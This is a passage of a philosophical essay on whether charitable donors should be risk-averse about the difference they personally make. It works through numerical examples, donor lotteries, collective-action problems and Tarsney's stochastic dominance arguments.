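A donor who is cautious about the total likes the insurance best and the lottery ticket least. A donor who is cautious about her own difference values the insurance and the lottery ticket equally, because each gives her a 1% chance of adding 100 units. So the theory supports Mustafa much better than Evie. Evie has a cautious reason to fund work on extinction as long as extinction would be among the worst outcomes. A dislike of ambiguity may move her back towards the steady programme, since nobody knows how much this work changes the odds.

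One can also ask why anyone should be cautious with other people's welfare. As Mogensen reports, Buchak thinks that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. Her example is an acquaintance whose injury is either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave him with mild or moderate pain either way. Buchak thinks we should use ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, by contrast, Snowden (2019) accepts that people may be cautious on their own behalf, but argues that when choosing for others we should maximise their expected welfare. Even if Buchak is right, her kind of caution protects the acquaintance from severe pain without ensuring that the helper makes a difference.

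One point in favour of caring about one's own difference is that caution about the world can have alarming implications. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies Buchak's theory to the survival of humanity. In his model, a billion years of great happiness is a hundred times as likely as a billion years of misery, so a donation that makes extinction less likely raises the expected good. But someone who gives enough extra weight to the worst outcome should prefer a charity that works to end humanity painlessly. Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion, and he expects many readers to take it as a sign that one of the premises is wrong. A donor who is cautious about her own difference would be very unlikely to fund that charity, because her money would almost certainly change nothing and, if it did change something, would probably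 do enormous harm. She would also turn down the charity that tries to prevent extinction, and would buy bednets instead.

### Whether making a difference is worth something in itself

If making a difference has value of its own, a donor can reasonably want to be sure of making some difference, as people do with other things they value. Greaves and colleagues suggest that this value is often meaning in life. Someone whose gifts save hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant with her life. If she instead gives the money to prevent extinction and it makes no difference, then in a clear sense she gave up her own comforts for nothing.

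They doubt that this motive makes sense, however. Many donors hope to find meaning by being benevolent. Once such a donor is convinced that her caution works against benevolence, they argue, it seems incoherent for her to think that acting on that caution gives her life more meaning than acting benevolently would. They call her position a "semi-egoistic halfway house".

The charge is fair against donors who look for meaning in benevolence itself. But a donor might instead look for it in having accomplished something, like a doctor who wants her patients to recover and also wants some of them to recover because of her. Such a donor has two aims, and she can coherently give up some of one for the other. But she has to admit that, in the running example, she gives up 1 unit of expected good, which might be somebody's life, to be sure that she has achieved something. This seems like spending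 money on herself, which most people think is permissible within limits, but she can't count it as part of what she gives.

It is also unclear why she should want each grant to succeed. If what matters is that her life as a whole makes a difference, she should be cautious about her total impact. Suppose she will face the choice in the running example 100 times, and the long shots succeed or fail independently. A hundred safe grants do 100 units of good. A hundred long shots do 200 on average, with a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If she takes the square root of her lifetime's difference, the long shots score about 10.95 on average and the safe grants score 10. So she should prefer a lifetime of long shots, even though she valued a single long shot at only a fiftieth of a safe grant.

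Adding up her gifts over a lifetime doesn't help Evie, because her chances are so small that no number of $1,000 gifts would make success likely. But she may not need to avert an extinction to have achieved something. A lifeguard can think her summer well spent even if nobody got into trouble, because swimmers were safer while she was there. If lowering the chance of a disaster counts as making a difference, work on extinction risk may make a difference quite reliably, and wanting a meaningful life is no longer a reason to prefer bednets.

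Some people feel this caution about other people's giving too. Suppose a major philanthropist moves millions of dollars from treating malnourished children to improving conditions on insect farms. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the insects can feel anything, but that there are so many of them that helping them has the higher expected value. An onlooker might object that, by her own estimate, there is a 99% chance the money will be wasted. He seems to dislike waste, whoever is responsible for it, and isn't trying to add meaning to his own life or the philanthropist's.

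That makes the caution look less self-absorbed than Greaves and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't avoid the collective problem. If the onlooker judged each grant separately, he would want Rio and Renzo each to choose Safe, and would get the worse result. To avoid that, he would have to judge their grants together.

### Being the one who causes the good

Many people think that what a person actually causes matters morally, as well as what she made likely. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed such cases as moral luck. Two people drive home drunk, each equally likely to kill someone. One gets home safely and the other hits a child who runs into the road. Most people judge the second driver more severely. If actually causing harm deserves extra blame, perhaps causing good deserves extra credit, which would give a donor a reason to prefer grants that are likely to work.

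This runs into the problem of Jacinta, who jumps into the pond ahead of a better rescuer. MacAskill gives a cruder example, in which someone pushes a paramedic aside to save the patient himself, less competently. Both cause a rescue, but neither deserves credit for getting in a better rescuer's way.

A defender could give credit only to people who made the good result more likely. That rules out Jacinta, who made the child less likely to survive, but it leaves Rio free to prefer Safe, because her grant helps whatever Renzo does. Alternatively, the defender could value somebody causing the good, no matter who. That also rules out Jacinta, but then Rio has no reason to insist on her own success, and two risky grants guarantee that one of the donors saves four lives.

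Even the narrower version assumes that people earn credit for benefits in the same way that they incur blame for harms. Greaves and colleagues cite the philosopher Liam Murphy, who thinks the two work differently. A rule against killing concerns what I do, so it forbids me to kill an innocent person even if doing so would prevent several other killings. Under a principle of beneficence, everyone shares the aim that people benefit as much as possible, so I should not help if that would stop others from helping more. Greaves and colleagues accept that a person's causal role may matter somewhat morally, and they connect this with what Bernard Williams called integrity. But they think that benevolence should come first when a child is drowning.

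Another defence holds that the world's improvement is valuable in itself. Imagine two lives that contain the same total happiness. One person starts out depressed and lonely and ends up surrounded by friends, while the other starts out happy and ends up miserable. Many people think the first life is better. If the same is true of the world, then a benevolent person should care whether things are getting better as well as how good they are.

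But improvement over time differs from the difference a donor makes. A donor who prevents a famine makes an enormous difference, even though nothing gets better than it was before. Things can also improve without her making any difference, as when a country grows richer without her help. Someone who values improvement should want the world to improve regardless of who improves it. She may be risk-averse about how the world changes over time, but that gives her no reason to be risk-averse about her own contribution.

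### Refusing to be ruled by tiny chances

Some donors turn down long shots because they think there is something wrong with chasing tiny probabilities. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares a charity that is certain to save a thousand happy lives with speculative research that has a one in a billion billion chance of producing a billion billion billion of them. The research has the same expected value as producing a billion happy lives for certain, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Barrett finds it extremely counterintuitive that its higher expected value makes the research the better choice.

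In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Part of his case is Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger offers to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if he promises enough, paying him has a higher expected value than keeping the money, so people who maximise expected value can end up needlessly poor.

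Monton's proposal might excuse Evie, provided she applies it to the chance that her gift matters and not to the chance of extinction. It doesn't excuse Mustafa or Rio, whose chances of success are 50%. Difference-making risk aversion also doesn't reliably stop tiny probabilities from determining a donor's choice. A donor who gives extra weight to harm may let a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe outweigh everything else, which is one way that St Jules's cautious donor could end up doing nothing. She could avoid this by giving less than full weight to vast harms as well as vast benefits, but then she would no longer be risk-averse about harm.

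In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) considers a philanthropist, Shivani, who ignores tiny chances of making a difference. With $10,000, Shivani could save about two lives by buying bednets through the Against Malaria Foundation. On the estimates Kosonen uses, spending the money on AI safety instead would lower the probability of human extinction by 1 in 10 billion, spending it on preventing pandemics would lower it by 1 in 50 trillion, and spending it on detecting asteroids would lower it by 1 in 33,000 trillion. If Shivani rounds all three probabilities down to zero, she should buy the bednets.

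One difficulty is deciding which chances to round down to zero, because any possibility can be divided finely enough to make each part very unlikely. Kosonen shows that the obvious solution, grouping together the cases in which a donor's choice leads to equally good results, can make her prefer the worse of two options. The example is a pair of space programmes that might extend humanity's future beyond the billion years it has left on Earth. The first gives a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The second gives a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. The second never does better than the first, and in one case it does worse. But someone who ignores any chance of 2% or less will drop the five-billion-year futures from both programmes, and then the second looks better. A donor who is merely averse to risk in the difference she makes never makes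 this mistake when she acts alone.

The other difficulty arises when many people each decide on their own. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 10,000 operators, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, and each ignores any chance below 1 in 1,000. Firing has a small downside, so none of them fires, and the asteroid almost certainly hits Earth. If they had all fired, they would have had a better than 99% chance of stopping it. Unlike Rio and Renzo, the operators all end up with a result they would hate.

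Kosonen's remedy is for each person to ask whether everyone facing such choices, taken together, has a reasonable chance of making a difference. She thinks it plausible that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the probability of a catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, which she does not consider negligible. So if Shivani accepts the remedy, she can no longer ignore the long shots. If she rejects it, she is in the same position as the operators. (The remedy works only if the chances are sufficiently independent. However many people pay Pascal's mugger, they will all get nothing if he has no magical powers.)

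A defender could try counting a person's own choices together but leaving out other people's. Kosonen reports that Monton already thinks a person should evaluate similar choices in her own life together, and not ignore a chance that adds up to something substantial. This makes sense if a rational person can commit herself to future choices, since she can't commit other people in the same way. But it doesn't help an operator who has only one shot, because she has no other shots of her own to count with it. The others' shots add to the chance of saving the Earth whether or not she controls them.

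### Knowingly joining in a worse outcome

Suppose Rio understands all this and knows that two safe grants are certain to do less good than two risky ones. If difference-making risk aversion settles her choice, she still chooses Safe and refuses a contract that would bind them both to Risky.

There are respectable reasons for accepting a total that is certain to be lower. In an example from Mogensen, Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5, and we could toss a coin that would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss would raise their total from 10 to 11 however it landed. But if both are cautious and square their probability of winning, each values the toss at only 2.75, and we might decline it out of respect for what they want. This reason doesn't apply to Rio, because the people she might save would want her to sign the contract.

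Greaves and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a case from Williams, in which Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Many philosophers who think he should shoot still see a strong moral reason against it, because he would be killing someone. Rio's reason is that she wants to be sure she has helped. This is easier to defend if she treats it as one aim among others and agrees to the contract when enough lives depend on it. When fewer lives depend on it, she has to accept that someone may die so that she can be sure of having saved somebody else.

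## Counting a group's difference instead of one's own

Rio and Renzo could have kept their caution and still done better if each had applied it to what they achieved together. On this view, the difference that matters is how much better the outcome is than if nobody in the group had done anything, with everyone outside it acting as they would have anyway.

For example, four donors might know that exactly one of four possibilities is true, and think each equally likely. Each donor can make a safe grant, which saves one person whichever possibility is true, or back one of four gambles. Each gamble depends on a different possibility, and saves five people if that possibility is true and nobody otherwise.

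A donor who takes the square root of the difference she makes herself scores the safe grant at 1 and any of the gambles at about 0.56. If all four donors choose this way, they make four safe grants and save four people. If they each back a different gamble, exactly one pays off, and they save five people for certain. Donors who take the square root of the difference they make together prefer the gambles, because saving five people scores about 2.24 and saving four scores 2.

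The donors do have to agree on who backs which gamble. If each picked one at random, they would have a 32% chance of saving nobody, and the group's score would average about 1.81. Four safe grants would then be better, even by the group's measure.

### Why the group escapes the trap

Greaves and colleagues note that strong collective defeat of goodness cannot occur within a group whose members are averse to risk in the difference they make together. The proof for donors who care about the total also applies here, because each member applies the curve to the same quantity, so all members assign the same score to any given combination of choices.

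This does require the members to be equally cautious, which Hong and Liu were not.

Even equally cautious members may get stuck in a worse equilibrium. Suppose all four donors in the example are about to make safe grants, and one of them considers switching to a gamble. The group would then have a 75% chance of saving three people and a 25% chance of saving eight. With the square root, that is worth about the same as saving 4.02 people for certain, so she slightly prefers to switch. If the donors are more cautious and use the logarithm, it is worth only about 3.8 people, so she doesn't switch. Yet if these more cautious donors had started with four gambles, they would have stayed with those too. Like Malin and Jill, they could move to the better result if they talked by phone.

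Group caution is a weaker reply to the argument about a single donor. In "Swap and sweeten", a donor chose to add 10 units for certain over a gamble that was better for the world. The example doesn't depend on the donor being one person. A committee that was cautious about its collective impact would make the same choice, and a lack of coordination couldn't explain it.

### Which group counts

Two cautious groups can have the same problem as Rio and Renzo. Suppose each group can choose between a safe programme and a risky one, and one group's risky programme does well when the other's does badly. Each group will choose the safe programme, and together they will do less good than they could have. Merging the groups would solve this, but the merged group could then have the same problem with a third. Greaves and colleagues ask why the relevant group should be just Rio and Renzo and not everyone.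 They suspect that this reasoning leads back to ordinary benevolence, though they do not work it out.

The choice of group can decide which grant a donor makes. In the running example, the safe grant adds 1 unit of good and the long shot has a 1% chance of adding 200. Suppose the donor counts her family's difference, and the rest of the family is sure to do 5 units of good. The safe grant then scores 2.45 and the long shot 2.36, so she makes the safe grant. If she instead counts the difference made by all the donors in her city, and the others are sure to do 10,000 units, the long shot is worth almost twice as much as the safe grant. Her choice switches when the others do around 25 units. The grants are the same in both cases, and it is hard to see why her choice should depend on which group she counts.

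The same problem arises over time. A donor who plans a whole year's gifts together may want to fund a series of long shots, but if she considers the last gift on its own, she will want it to be safe.

The problem also arises between donors and their advisers. An adviser with 100 clients might be as cautious about their combined impact as each client is about his own. She would recommend mostly long shots, since some of them will probably succeed, but each client would reject the advice because his own long shot will probably fail.

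If the group includes everyone, its difference is the total good in the world minus the good there would have been if nobody had tried to help. Any one grant is a tiny part of that sum, so a donor whose grant's success is independent of the rest should act almost exactly as if she were maximising expected value. The two views still differ in principle, because the group's difference excludes the good that luck provides. If a coin toss decides how well the world does without anyone's help, humanity as a whole could face "Swap and sweeten" and choose the worse gamble. But a donor who has stopped caring which people do the good has little reason to care whether people or luck did it. If she stops subtracting what luck provides, she is risk averse about the total good in the world.

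A defender might count the difference made by a moral community, such as a movement or humanity as a whole, arguing that what a community achieves can give meaning to a shared project. Suppose humanity spent everything it had on helping shrimp that turned out to feel nothing, or on preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen. It would have wasted the money, and arguably also the goodwill and the chance of progress that make the human project worth being part of. Wanting to avoid that waste seems a better motive than wanting to be the hero oneself.

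Risk aversion about impact gives a community a reason not to stake everything on one idea, but it gives any particular member a much weaker reason to avoid risky projects. If other members are already buying plenty of bednets, the community will have achieved something whatever Evie does with her $1,000, so she can fund work on preventing extinction without putting that at risk.

Another possible boundary is the group that can make decisions and act on them. Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, argues that collective agents can have moral duties of their own, and that these give their members "membership duties". On this view, a foundation or a state would count as a group, but strangers who happen to give money would not. This boundary is less arbitrary, but one person can still belong to several such groups. Collins points out that citizens of powerful democracies may have many weighty membership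 duties. A citizen may also sit on the board of a charity and belong to a church, and would get a different answer about the long shot from each group.

### A hundred long shots

Suppose 100 donors face the choice in the running example, and each long shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. They agree to pool their results, so each donor counts a hundredth of what the group achieves as their own.

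| What the group funds | Average good done | Chance of achieving nothing | Average score of one donor's share (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 safe grants | 100 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 100 long shots | 200 | 37% | 1.10 |
| 12 safe grants and 88 long shots | 188 | 0% | 1.16 |

As with one donor's lifetime of long shots, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds. Each success gives every donor a 2-unit share. These shares make the long shots more attractive than the safe grants, even though each donor would value her own long shot at only 0.14.

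The mixture in the last row does even better. If 99 donors have funded long shots, there is a 37% chance that all 99 grants fail, and the hundredth donor's safe grant would then be the only one that did any good. So a cautious group would keep about a dozen safe grants, and its members wouldn't mind which of them made those grants.

The size of the pool also matters. Funding only long shots becomes better than funding only safe grants at roughly 75 donors. If 50 donors all fund long shots, a share scores only about 0.87, so they would rather all fund safe grants. If 1,000 donors do, a share scores about 1.40, close to the 1.41 that a guaranteed 2 units would score.

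But the difference a donor makes is what would be lost if she withdrew, not her share of the group's result. If one of the 100 donors withdraws and her long shot goes unfunded, the other 99 go ahead as before. The world loses a 1% chance of 200 units, which a donor who is cautious about her own difference still values at 0.14, just as she did before joining the pool. In this case, pooling helps only donors who count their share of the group's result instead.

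An analogy with collective harm gives some support to counting shares. *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* describes cases in which people together cause a serious harm although no single act seems to make a difference. For example, climate change would surely be just as bad with one fewer driver on the road. Anyone who thinks the driver is still partly responsible for the harm might also think a donor whose own grant failed is partly responsible for the good her group did.

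Counting shares can lead to bad choices, however, as Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons*. Four people can rescue 100 trapped miners, which gives each a share of 25 lives. One of the four could instead save ten other people on her own, and a fifth rescuer is ready to take her place. If she compares 25 with 10, she stays and the ten die. (Shapley values, which divide credit according to what each person would add to groups of every size, are a more careful way of counting shares.) In the pool of long shots, a donor's share and the good that her own grant adds both average 2 units, so the two measures differ only in risk.

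### Spreading a single gift

A donor may be able to get the benefit of a pool by dividing her own money instead of joining one. Whether this works depends on what the money buys.

Suppose a donor can give to 100 projects, each with a 1% chance of working. Her money doesn't affect that chance, but it lets more people benefit if a project works. For example, a project might be a new treatment that either works or doesn't, with her money paying for doses. Giving $1,000 to one project has a 1% chance of doing 200 units of good. Giving $10 to each of the 100 has a 63% chance of doing at least 2 units, and scores 1.10, the same as a share in the pool. She makes that difference herself, since each project that works would have helped fewer people without her $10. Mustafa's split between two charities works the same way.

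Now suppose that the money buys a better chance of success, as it might by funding research that either leads to a breakthrough or doesn't. If $1,000 raises one project's chance of success by 1 percentage point, $10 raises it by a hundredth of that. Dividing the money among 100 projects gives the donor 100 chances of 1 in 10,000 to make a difference of 200 units. Together they give her about a 1% chance, which she still values at 0.14. Evie is in this position, because her money can make extinction less likely but can't buy a small part of humanity's survival.

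This also qualifies the result about pools. If the money buys a share of the payoff and the pool spreads every gift evenly across all the projects, a donor who withdraws slightly reduces the payoff of each project that succeeds. The pool then reduces the risk to her own difference as well, though she could get the same reduction by dividing her gift among the 100 projects herself.

Snowden (2015) considers whether caution gives altruists a reason to split their donations, and denies that they should want to reduce this kind of risk at all. On his view, a donor making a single gift does best to give it all to one charity.

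### Donor lotteries

In a donor lottery, people put money into a pot and the organiser draws one of them at random to decide where all of it goes. The chance of winning is proportional to the stake, so $1,000 in a pot of $100,000 buys a 1% chance of directing the whole sum. On average, each donor directs as much money as she put in. The lottery is attractive because only the winner has to research where to give, and because $100,000 can start projects that $1,000 can't.

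Suppose $1,000 given directly does 1 unit of good, while the winner's research and the larger sum raise the good done by the pot from 100 units to 120. A ticket then gives a donor a 1% chance of directing 120 units of good, or 1.2 on average. If she values her impact at the square root of the good she directs, the ticket is worth 0.11 to her and her direct gift is worth 1, so she refuses to enter. To change her mind, the pot would have to do 10,000 units of good, 100 times as much per dollar as her direct gift. Even if she bought such a ticket every year for 40 years, she would have a 67% chance of never winning.

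This way of scoring the ticket assumes that she achieves nothing if she loses, but someone else then gives her money away. If the other entrants share her standard of good and research as carefully as she would, the pot does 120 units of good whoever wins, and it would have done 118.8 without her $1,000. She is therefore certain to add 1.2 units by entering, so a donor who is cautious about the difference she makes should enter. If she still refuses because she wants to be the one who chooses, her position is close to Jacinta's at the pond.

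She has a better reason to refuse if she distrusts the other entrants' judgement, or if a wealthy backer tops up the pot to a fixed size, since her stake may then only save the backer money.

Even donors who don't mind the risk may doubt that the research is worth the effort. In a 2025 discussion of *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*, one critic estimated that a few dedicated months of research would take a winner about 500 hours, for a grant of perhaps $100,000 to $200,000. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth $25,000, a quarter of the smaller grant. The critic acknowledged that a winner could let professional grantmakers decide, but worried that winners would overrate their own ability.

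### Changing what a donor compares

A donor who doesn't want to count the difference a group makes could keep counting the difference she makes herself, but measure it differently. St Jules proposes several ways to do this, partly because he objects to treating "doing nothing" as special.

One approach is to make each comparison in both directions. The donor scores an option by how it compares with the default, then subtracts the score that the default would get if the option were the starting point. This solves the problem of whether to persuade your friend to make a safer and better grant. Speaking up makes things 2.5 lives better or 1.5 lives worse, with equal chances. Staying silent, compared with speaking up, makes things 2.5 lives worse or 1.5 lives better. However much you dislike losses, the first gamble is preferable, so you give him the advice.

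A donor can also treat each available option in turn as the starting point, compare the others with it, and add up the results. This can make her favour long shots more than a donor who maximises expected value. St Jules compares saving one life for certain with a one in a million chance of saving a million. Switching from the gamble to the sure thing will almost certainly gain one life, but has a tiny chance of giving up 999,999. If the donor gives large losses much more than proportional weight, that tiny chance outweighs the likely gain. She then chooses the gamble as a kind of insurance against the large loss, even though the two options have the same expected value.

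This would not happen with every concave curve, although St Jules guesses, without a formal proof, that it would. A donor might count losses in full and give less than full weight only to gains. She would then dislike giving up the gamble's prize no more than in proportion to its size, and would still choose the sure life.

Another drawback of these methods is that whether a donor prefers A to B can depend on whether C is available, even if she would never choose C. St Jules finds this tolerable where there is a good explanation for it. This dependence is awkward for one of his other proposals, which compares each option with picking one at random. The donor's choice could depend on whether pressing a button with the left hand and pressing it with the right count as one option or two.

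St Jules also proposes comparing outcomes by rank. The donor ranks the possible outcomes of an option, and of doing nothing, from worst to best, then compares worst with worst and best with best, rather than heads with heads and tails with tails. In "Swap and sweeten", doing nothing gives 0 or 10, Level gives 10 or 20, and Sweetened gives 10 or 25. By rank, Level adds 10 to both the worst and the best outcome, while Sweetened adds 10 to the worst and 15 to the best. The cautious donor now chooses Sweetened, as she should, and never chooses an option that another stochastically dominates.

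Comparing outcomes by rank also removes one reason for doing nothing. Almost anything a donor does might cause a tornado somewhere through a long chain of accidents, and might equally well prevent one. If she compares outcomes case by case, the tornado she might cause weighs more heavily than the one she might prevent, but the two cancel out when she compares by rank.

The drawback is that she has to care about parts of the world that she can't affect. Suppose the donor in the running example thinks the total for the rest of the world is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000 units. At almost every rank, funding the long shot makes the outcome 2 units better, because a 1% chance of 200 extra units slightly raises the chance of reaching each level. The long shot then scores about 1.41 and the safe grant 1, so most of her caution has disappeared, even though the only change is in her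 uncertainty about people she will never help or harm. She could leave those people out before ranking the outcomes, but then she might again choose a stochastically dominated option. St Jules also concedes that a donor might think the difference she makes just is the case-by-case comparison.

Ranking the outcomes doesn't help Rio and Renzo either. If Renzo chooses Risky and Rio does nothing, the total is 0 or 4. If Rio chooses Safe instead, the total is 1.5 or 5.5, which is 1.5 better in both the worst case and the best case. If she chooses Risky, the total is always 4, which is 4 better than the worst case and no better than the best. Using the square root, she scores Safe at 1.22 and Risky at 1, as before. She gets the same scores if Renzo chooses Safe, so both donors still choose Safe.

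## Many donors whose risks are opposed, independent or shared

Rio and Renzo could have guaranteed a better result because one of their risky grants was sure to succeed if the other failed. Real grants are rarely related in this way. Often one grant's success is unrelated to another's, and sometimes many grants rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together. How much good is lost through difference-making risk aversion depends on which of these cases the donors' grants most resemble.

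### A thousand donors

Suppose 1,000 donors each face the choice in the running example. If they all make the safe grant, they do 1,000 units of good for certain. If they all fund independent long shots, on average 10 will succeed and do 2,000 units of good in total. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically falls from its average, is about 630 units. The long shots do more good than the safe grants if at least six succeed, and the chance of that is about 93%. There is a 4% chance of exactly five successes, which would be a tie, and a 3% chance of fewer.

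Someone who values outcomes by the square root of the total good would want all 1,000 donors to fund long shots, even if there were no other good in the world. On that measure, the 1,000 long shots together score about 44 on average, and the 1,000 safe grants score 31.6. But if each donor is instead risk-averse about the difference they make themselves, they all choose the safe grant, and together they give up half of the good they could have expected to do.

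This is not strong collective defeat of goodness, because there is a 1 in 23,000 chance that every long shot would fail. Any combination that includes some long shots might do less than 1,000 units of good, so none statewise dominates 1,000 safe grants. A defender can fairly say that these donors gave up some good in return for some protection. But the protection is worth less as the group grows. With 100 donors, the long shots have a 37% chance of doing worse than the safe grants. With 1,000 donors the chance is 3%, and with 10,000 it is about 1 in 100 million.

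To have the certainty that Rio and Renzo had, the donors would need long shots that offset one another, as the four donors' gambles did. If exactly one of 100 equally likely theories is true and ten donors back each, ten long shots will succeed, so the donors are certain to do 2,000 units of good. Their safe grants are then statewise dominated, as Rio and Renzo's were.

### One unknown behind every grant

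At the other extreme, every long shot might depend on the same unknown. The 1,000 donors together then have a 1% chance of doing 200,000 units of good, and otherwise do no good. The average is still 2,000, but adding donors no longer makes failure less likely.

Long shots can also be linked more loosely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approach behind them is sound. If it is, each long shot has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each long shot still has a 1% chance overall. The correlation between any two is only about 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. Yet there is a 50% chance that they all fail, even with a million donors.

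| What the 1,000 donors fund | Average good done | Chance of doing less than 1,000 | Average square root of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe grants | 1,000 | 0% | 31.6 |
| Long shots that offset one another | 2,000 | 0% | 44.7 |
| Independent long shots | 2,000 | 3% | 44.1 |
| Long shots that share one 50% condition | 2,000 | 50% | 31.4 |
| Long shots that all succeed or fail together | 2,000 | 99% | 4.5 |

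The last column assumes that the world contains no other good. Caution about the total then favours the safe grants when all the long shots depend on one unknown. Even so, the best mixture includes about 15 long shots, because their prize is large enough to justify a small sacrifice elsewhere.

When the long shots share only the 50% condition, one unit of other good in the world is enough to put them ahead of the safe grants again. When the long shots all succeed or fail together, the 1,000 donors face the single donor's choice with every number multiplied by 1,000. She switched to the long shot once this background good reached about 25 units, so they should switch at about 25,000. With 10 million units, they would be almost neutral about risk, as she was with 10,000.

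So even a thousand grants that depend on one unknown, as grants for AI safety sometimes do, can be a small risk for the world as a whole. The size of that risk depends on whether the grants' possible benefit is small compared with everything else, and whether the unknown also affects how the rest of the world fares.

None of this affects a donor who is cautious about the difference she makes herself. In every row of the table, her long shot has a 1% chance of adding 200 units, so she always makes the safe grant. If the risks are opposed, the world misses out on a result that was certain to be better. If they are shared, and the world holds little else of value, she happens to choose much as someone cautious about the total would.

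### When the rest of the world is uncertain

So far the background has been a known amount, and the results have depended on using the square root. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that if uncertainty about the background is wide enough and has the right shape, a grant with a higher expected value stochastically dominates a safer one. This means that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total good, so anyone who cares only about the total should prefer it, however cautious they are.

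Tarsney divides the value of the outcome into what the choice yields and a background that the agent can't affect. For someone choosing a retirement fund, the background includes her other assets, whose future value she doesn't know. He assumes that the total value is the sum of the two parts and that they are independent, so the background is no more likely to be good when the choice turns out well than when it turns out badly.

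His basic example compares doing nothing with a gamble that has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Considered alone, the gamble doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might make things worse. But suppose someone wants the total to reach a certain level. The gamble helps if it succeeds when the background is up to 2 units short of that level, and hurts if it fails when the background is less than 1 unit above it. Success and failure are equally likely, and the range where the gamble helps is twice as wide as the range where it hurts. So the gamble improves the chance of reaching the level unless the background is at least as likely to fall in the narrower range as in the wider one.

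If the same is true of every level, the gamble dominates doing nothing. This holds whenever the background's probability density (the height of the curve showing how likely each amount is) never falls by more than a factor of 2 within any 3 units. A wider spread flattens the curve, which makes this condition easier to meet.

Tarsney generalises this as the Upper Bound Theorem. Applying it to the running example means comparing the chances that each grant adds at least a given amount. For amounts between 1 and 200 units, the long shot's chance is 1 percentage point higher than the safe grant's, which gives an advantage of 1.99 over those 199 units. For amounts up to 1 unit, its chance is 99 points lower, which gives a disadvantage of 0.99. The ratio of advantage to disadvantage is about 2.01. By the theorem, the long shot dominates if the density of the background never varies by more than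 that factor within any 200-unit range.

That condition is sufficient but not necessary. Tarsney illustrates his results with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls away on each side at a constant percentage rate. He sets its width so that the background has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of the centre, and considers even this range much too narrow for anyone who cares about the total value of the world. If a unit is one life, the density varies by a factor of about 3.3 over 200 units, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the long shot dominates. Calculating the chances directly shows that it does. For example, the long shot gives a 27.9% chance of reaching 100 units above the centre, compared with 27.6% for the safe grant, and it has a better chance at every other level too.

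The result extends to all 1,000 donors if their long shots are independent. Suppose they all start with safe grants and switch one at a time. Each switch improves the prospects for the total, because the other donors' grants only add to the background that is independent of the switching donor's grant. After all 1,000 switches, the long shots together dominate the safe grants. The donors don't have the certainty that Rio and Renzo had, since the long shots may all still fail, but the argument shows that this caution can work against the good even without opposed risks. In these conditions, each donor who makes the safe grant is already choosing a dominated option, as the donor in "Swap and sweeten" did, but without any contrived link between her grant and the state of the world.

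The argument fails if the long shots all depend on one unknown, because the other donors' grants are then not independent of hers. The group then chooses between 1,000 units for certain and a 1% chance of 200,000. With a Laplace distribution, a single long shot dominates a safe grant once the distribution's 95% range extends about 375 units on either side of the centre. For 1,000 long shots that succeed or fail together to dominate 1,000 safe grants, the range has to extend about 375,000 units on either side.

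### How much depends on the extremes

Tarsney's result requires what he calls large tails, meaning that the probability of very good and very bad backgrounds must not fall too quickly as they become more extreme. A normal distribution doesn't qualify because, far enough below its centre, its density falls so steeply that the safe grant is more likely to reach a given level. The long shot also can't dominate if there is a limit to how bad the world could be, for the reason given earlier.

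A donor could therefore defend the safe grant by denying that the tails are large, but this defence can be very weak. If the background follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10,000 units, the safe grant has the advantage only at levels about 80 standard deviations or more below the mean. A donor who chose it for that reason would have to care enormously about almost impossible outcomes.

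Donors like Evie have a better defence. Tarsney's Lower Bound Theorem gives a condition that any dominant option must meet, and gambles that rely on tiny probabilities often fail it. A long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than its chance of success. The safe grant, which adds 1 unit, raises the chance of reaching a level by the probability that the background is less than 1 unit short of it. If that probability exceeds the long shot's chance of success for some level, the long shot can't dominate the safe grant, however large its prize. With Tarsney's Laplace distribution, no long shot whose chance of success is below about 0.3% can dominate the safe grant.

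Evie's $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. If a health charity would certainly do 1 unit of good with it, work on extinction could stochastically dominate the charity only if Evie were so uncertain about the value of everything else, including whatever exists far from Earth, that every 1-unit range of that value had a probability below one in a trillion trillion. Tarsney proposes that an option is rationally permissible whenever nothing stochastically dominates it. On his view, Evie may choose the health charity if her uncertainty is narrower than this, while a donor facing the 1% long shot usually may not choose the safer option. The more uncertain Evie should be about the value of everything else, the smaller the chance of preventing extinction that would be enough to rule out the health charity.

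### Adding risks and dividing them

Economists have long argued about whether a large number of gambles is safer than one. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, describes offering some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused a single bet but said he would accept a hundred. His answer sounds sensible, because a hundred such bets make $5,000 on average and have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money.

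Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility, and would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach along the way, cannot consistently accept a series of 100 such bets. After 99 bets he would refuse the last one, whatever he had won or lost, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

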